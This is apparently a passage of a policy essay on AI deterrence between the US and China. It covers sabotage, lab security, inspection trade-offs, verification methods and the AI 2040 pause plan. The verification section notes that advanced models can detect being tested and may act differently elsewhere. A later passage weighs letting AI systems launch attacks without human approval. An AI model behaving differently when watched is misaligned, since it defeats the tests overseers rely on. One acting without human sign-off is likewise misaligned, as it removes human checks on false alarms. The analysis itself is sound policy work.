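Theft affects deterrence in two opposite ways. A state that can copy its rival's models has less reason to fear being left behind, and so less reason to attack. But the leader responds to theft by becoming more secretive. Mahmood lists defenses against distillation, including altering a model's outputs and limiting the information it gives. These would also mislead a foreign analyst trying only to measure the model's ability.

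### How secure a laboratory should be

Delaney concludes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want American laboratories to reach security level 5. That is the highest level on a scale for AI developers, and it is meant to withstand even the most capable states. With weaker security, China could see what the laboratories were doing and disrupt them with cyberattacks, so it would have less need for missiles. Anyone who would rather the United States won the race should want the laboratories to reach level 5.

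Barnett and Scher write that a sabotage regime requires security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. This narrow range may shrink as AI gives small groups hacking skills that only governments used to have. A laboratory would then need stronger defenses against criminals, which might also shut out foreign governments.

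Delaney's conclusion follows if deterrence depends on cyberattacks, but it is poor guidance for anyone who runs a laboratory. An intruder who can read a model's weights can probably copy them, and every copy creates another opportunity for theft or loss of control. A company that leaves a weakness for a responsible foreign government to find cannot ensure that nobody else will find it. Agreed inspection could restore the visibility that strong security removes, without exposing the models to every skilled intruder, but it could not restore the vulnerability to sabotage. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one supports MAIM.

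### The trade-off in inspection

Inspectors may learn more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that the inspected state is complying, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

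A simplified version of their model shows how these requirements can conflict. Let τ be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. Cheating gains the inspected state G if it succeeds and costs it P if inspectors catch it, so the state complies when

τ > G / (G + P).

The inspecting state could attack, with a chance of success s that rises as its inspectors learn more. If a successful attack is worth V, any attack costs C, and the agreement is worth D, the inspecting state keeps its word when

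sV − C < D.

With invented values of G = 60 and P = 40, inspectors must catch at least 60% of cheats. With V = 100, C = 20 and D = 30, an attack becomes worthwhile once its chance of success passes 50%. If that chance is 20% without inspection and rises by three percentage points for every ten points of detection, it is only 38% at 60% detection, so an agreement is possible. If it rises by six points instead, it reaches 50% when inspectors catch only half of all cheats, so no level of inspection can catch enough cheats without making an attack worthwhile.

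Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The states could make monitoring as good as necessary without leaving either one militarily worse off than it would be without an agreement. This changes the lesson of Debs and Monteiro's model, in which hidden arming causes war. States could in principle open up, so hidden arming leads to war only if the watching state cannot promise not to exploit what it learns.

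Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to be sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's cooperation. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it feared the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

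The trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or easily mistaken for something legitimate, because inspectors must look more closely and in more places. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which requires large plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. A limit on datacenters resembles the ban on production, while a ban on an intelligence recursion is closer to the ban on bomb-making, because the work takes place inside ordinary research and a company could start it quickly.

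The trade-off also depends on what other secrets inspectors might see. Inspection is less risky where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them. American AI companies partly fit this description, but their datacenters also hold customers' data and may be used for military work. China publishes less and its companies are closer to the state, so inspectors there would probably learn more that Beijing wants to hide.

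MAIM makes an agreement harder in one respect, because it calls for states to leave their projects easy to disable, which raises the initial chance of a successful attack. In the severe case above, hardening that cut this chance from 20% to 10% would make an agreement possible, with detection anywhere from 60% to about 67%. MAIM's supporters could reply that an attacker would gain little by disabling a project that is not seeking dominance.

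In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse a state that is complying. Inspectors of AI projects would sometimes raise false alarms, so an agreement would need a way to settle disputed evidence before anyone acted on it.

### What inspectors could check

Some verification methods, such as satellite imagery, need no cooperation, while others need access to a site or special features in the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information but accepts this risk because racing would be more dangerous. The table compares the main options.

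| Method | What it reveals | What it conceals | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | Number and location of declared chips | What the chips are computing | Access, and a way to find undeclared chips |
| Chips report their location | Roughly where each chip is | What the chips are computing | Secure hardware that both states trust |
| Inspectors examine a datacenter's work | Size and type of computing jobs | Algorithms and data, if inspectors see only summaries | A way to check the summaries without seeing the secrets |
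| An AI verifier examines records on site | A short verdict on compliance | The records behind the verdict | A verifier that neither side can corrupt |
| Each state holds an off-switch for the other's chips | Whether the switch works, if the states test it | All of the work | Protection against tampering and misuse |

Counting chips is the most practical form of agreed inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as feasible immediately, if governments let international inspectors into datacenters to count the chips and install cameras that would show whether any were removed. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of a site's declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

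Sampling cannot find chips that a state never declared. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, explains that it is harder to verify that something does not exist than that it does. If inspectors could account for 95% of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, the missing 750,000 would have almost as much computing capacity as the New Carlisle site in Indiana. The missing chips might be broken, in storage or scattered among small businesses, but inspectors could not rule out a secret project.

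Chips could also report their own locations. Signals travel at most 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometers of it. This estimate is accurate enough to detect most smuggling between distant countries but too imprecise to help aim a missile, so it largely avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Both states would have to trust that nobody had copied a chip's identity to another machine.

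Neither kind of count reveals whether a datacenter is being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Inspectors could learn more from records of large computing jobs, or from the staff. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists access to personnel as one method of verification, and interviews might show whether people or AI systems were directing the research. But researchers also know the company's most valuable methods, and interviews could expose those too.

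An AI verifier might reduce this risk. It would read the records inside the laboratory and release only a verdict, and both states could then watch the verifier being deleted. A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" carries at most one bit of information, but a thousand verdicts could carry a thousand bits, so an agreement would have to limit the number and type of questions. The host would also worry that the verifier could secretly send out data, and the visitor would worry that the host had tampered with it.

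Testing the verifier beforehand might not settle these worries, because advanced models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Detecting a test does not always change a model's behavior, but inspectors could not assume that the model would behave the same way elsewhere. They would face the same problem if they tested a rival's model to learn what it could do. Records of the computing work are better evidence in this respect, because they do not depend on how a model behaves during a test.

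An off-switch reveals no research secrets, but a rival could use it as a weapon. If each country's chips stopped working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country, either could halt the other's chips almost instantly and with little direct loss to itself. Each would be relying on the other to hold back for fear that its own chips would be stopped too. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development worldwide.

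*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, concludes that workable approaches to verification exist. It predicts severe political resistance to detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons, and recommends research now to reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements. These findings are encouraging for datacenters, but even a workable method requires governments to let inspectors in.

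### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to any inspection of each other's AI projects. Their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). An earlier dialogue began in Geneva in 2024.

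Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua authors, warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to distinguish a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack, and may treat failures as hostile acts. Xiao recommends stronger channels for communicating about major AI incidents, which could help with this problem under MAIM. A government whose datacenter failed could ask a rival whether it was responsible, but the rival would deny sabotage whether or not it was guilty. The channel would be more useful to a government that had lost control of an AI system and wanted to warn others, because they would have good reason to believe the warning.

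The Tsinghua collection also describes two general promises by the two governments. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always stay under human control. After the leaders' meeting in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI. Neither promise gives either side information about what the other's laboratories are doing.

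Domestic audits would not reassure Beijing about an American lead unless it could see the findings and had reason to trust them. If American companies hired outside auditors, though, the audits might make the companies safer and give the auditors useful practice.

Sun Chenghao, another of the Tsinghua authors, thinks mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities will be difficult in the near term because the two countries lack trust and reliable verification. Sun would begin with less sensitive subjects. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use the dialogue more ambitiously by developing joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and preparing ways to verify compliance. It reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research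 through international coordination.

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can enable rivals to accept arms control, according to New Books Network's summary (2026). Such an agreement would still have to meet both requirements that Vaynman set out with Coe.

### A pause with datacenters as hostages

The most detailed proposal for combining cooperation with the threat of attack comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the two governments spend that decade making AI safe and spreading its power widely. Society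 would still change quickly during the slowdown, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Under the agreement described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, both countries would pause progress in AI software from about 2030, just before AI could rapidly improve itself, but would keep adding computing power. Companies could study new algorithms only if they published them, and a joint body called the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use.

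Plan A backs the agreement with what it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put almost all its datacenters in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, within American reach. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's datacenters.

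This arrangement is more deliberate than MAIM. Both sides accept the vulnerability in advance, and they agree on inspections and on which activity is forbidden before anyone has to threaten an attack. This avoids the circularity that Abecassis saw in using threats to obtain inspectors. However, it requires far more trust at the start and still depends on detecting cheating quickly.

Open research would help with detection. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that the world could then learn which developments are dangerous and stop them. But publication would also give a cheater a library of banned methods to use immediately. Secret projects are a further problem for detection. The Plan A team considered a covert Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam and judged that it would probably fail, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team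 members had differing intuitions about such projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

Forethought's main objection is that the pause would become more dangerous to break every year. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion (a very rapid intelligence recursion) about five times as fast. If C is the amount of computing power relative to 2030, the explosion speeds up by a factor of

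5^(log₁₀ C).

The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year | Computing power relative to 2030 | Increase in speed | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 | About 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 | About 600 times | Less than a day |

By 2040, inspectors who took three days to confirm a violation could be too late. Even if they were faster, a cheater might copy its models elsewhere before its datacenters were destroyed. Forethought also doubts that a third power would fit into the arrangement. If Europe caught up and put some of its datacenters within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the latter.

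Forethought worries most that the victim of cheating would not carry out the threat. Suppose the United States broke the agreement in 2040, when the scenario gives it 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. If China destroyed the American datacenters, it would lose its own in return. Each country would be left with chips in storage that the other could not reach, of which the United States would own 80% and China 8%. China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much, so it might prefer to race. Carrying out the threat would also mean destroying the factories and robots that could rebuild the datacenters, and with them much of both economies.

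As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also remove a person's chance to question a false alarm. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, already fears that such exposed datacenters would invite preemption, seizure or rapid destruction in a false alarm. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike give a government time to think, but a government that might lose its datacenters at any moment would feel pressure to use them first. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests.

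Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but leans toward reversing it, by freezing the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. This resembles the limits on chips and datacenters that Abecassis prefers. If the agreement broke down, the race that followed would be slower and less dangerous. Governments could also add computing power later if they found a reliable way to verify its use, which would be much easier than destroying valuable datacenters they had already built. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, so governments would need strong laboratory security and ways to make the best algorithms useless on a small number of chips.
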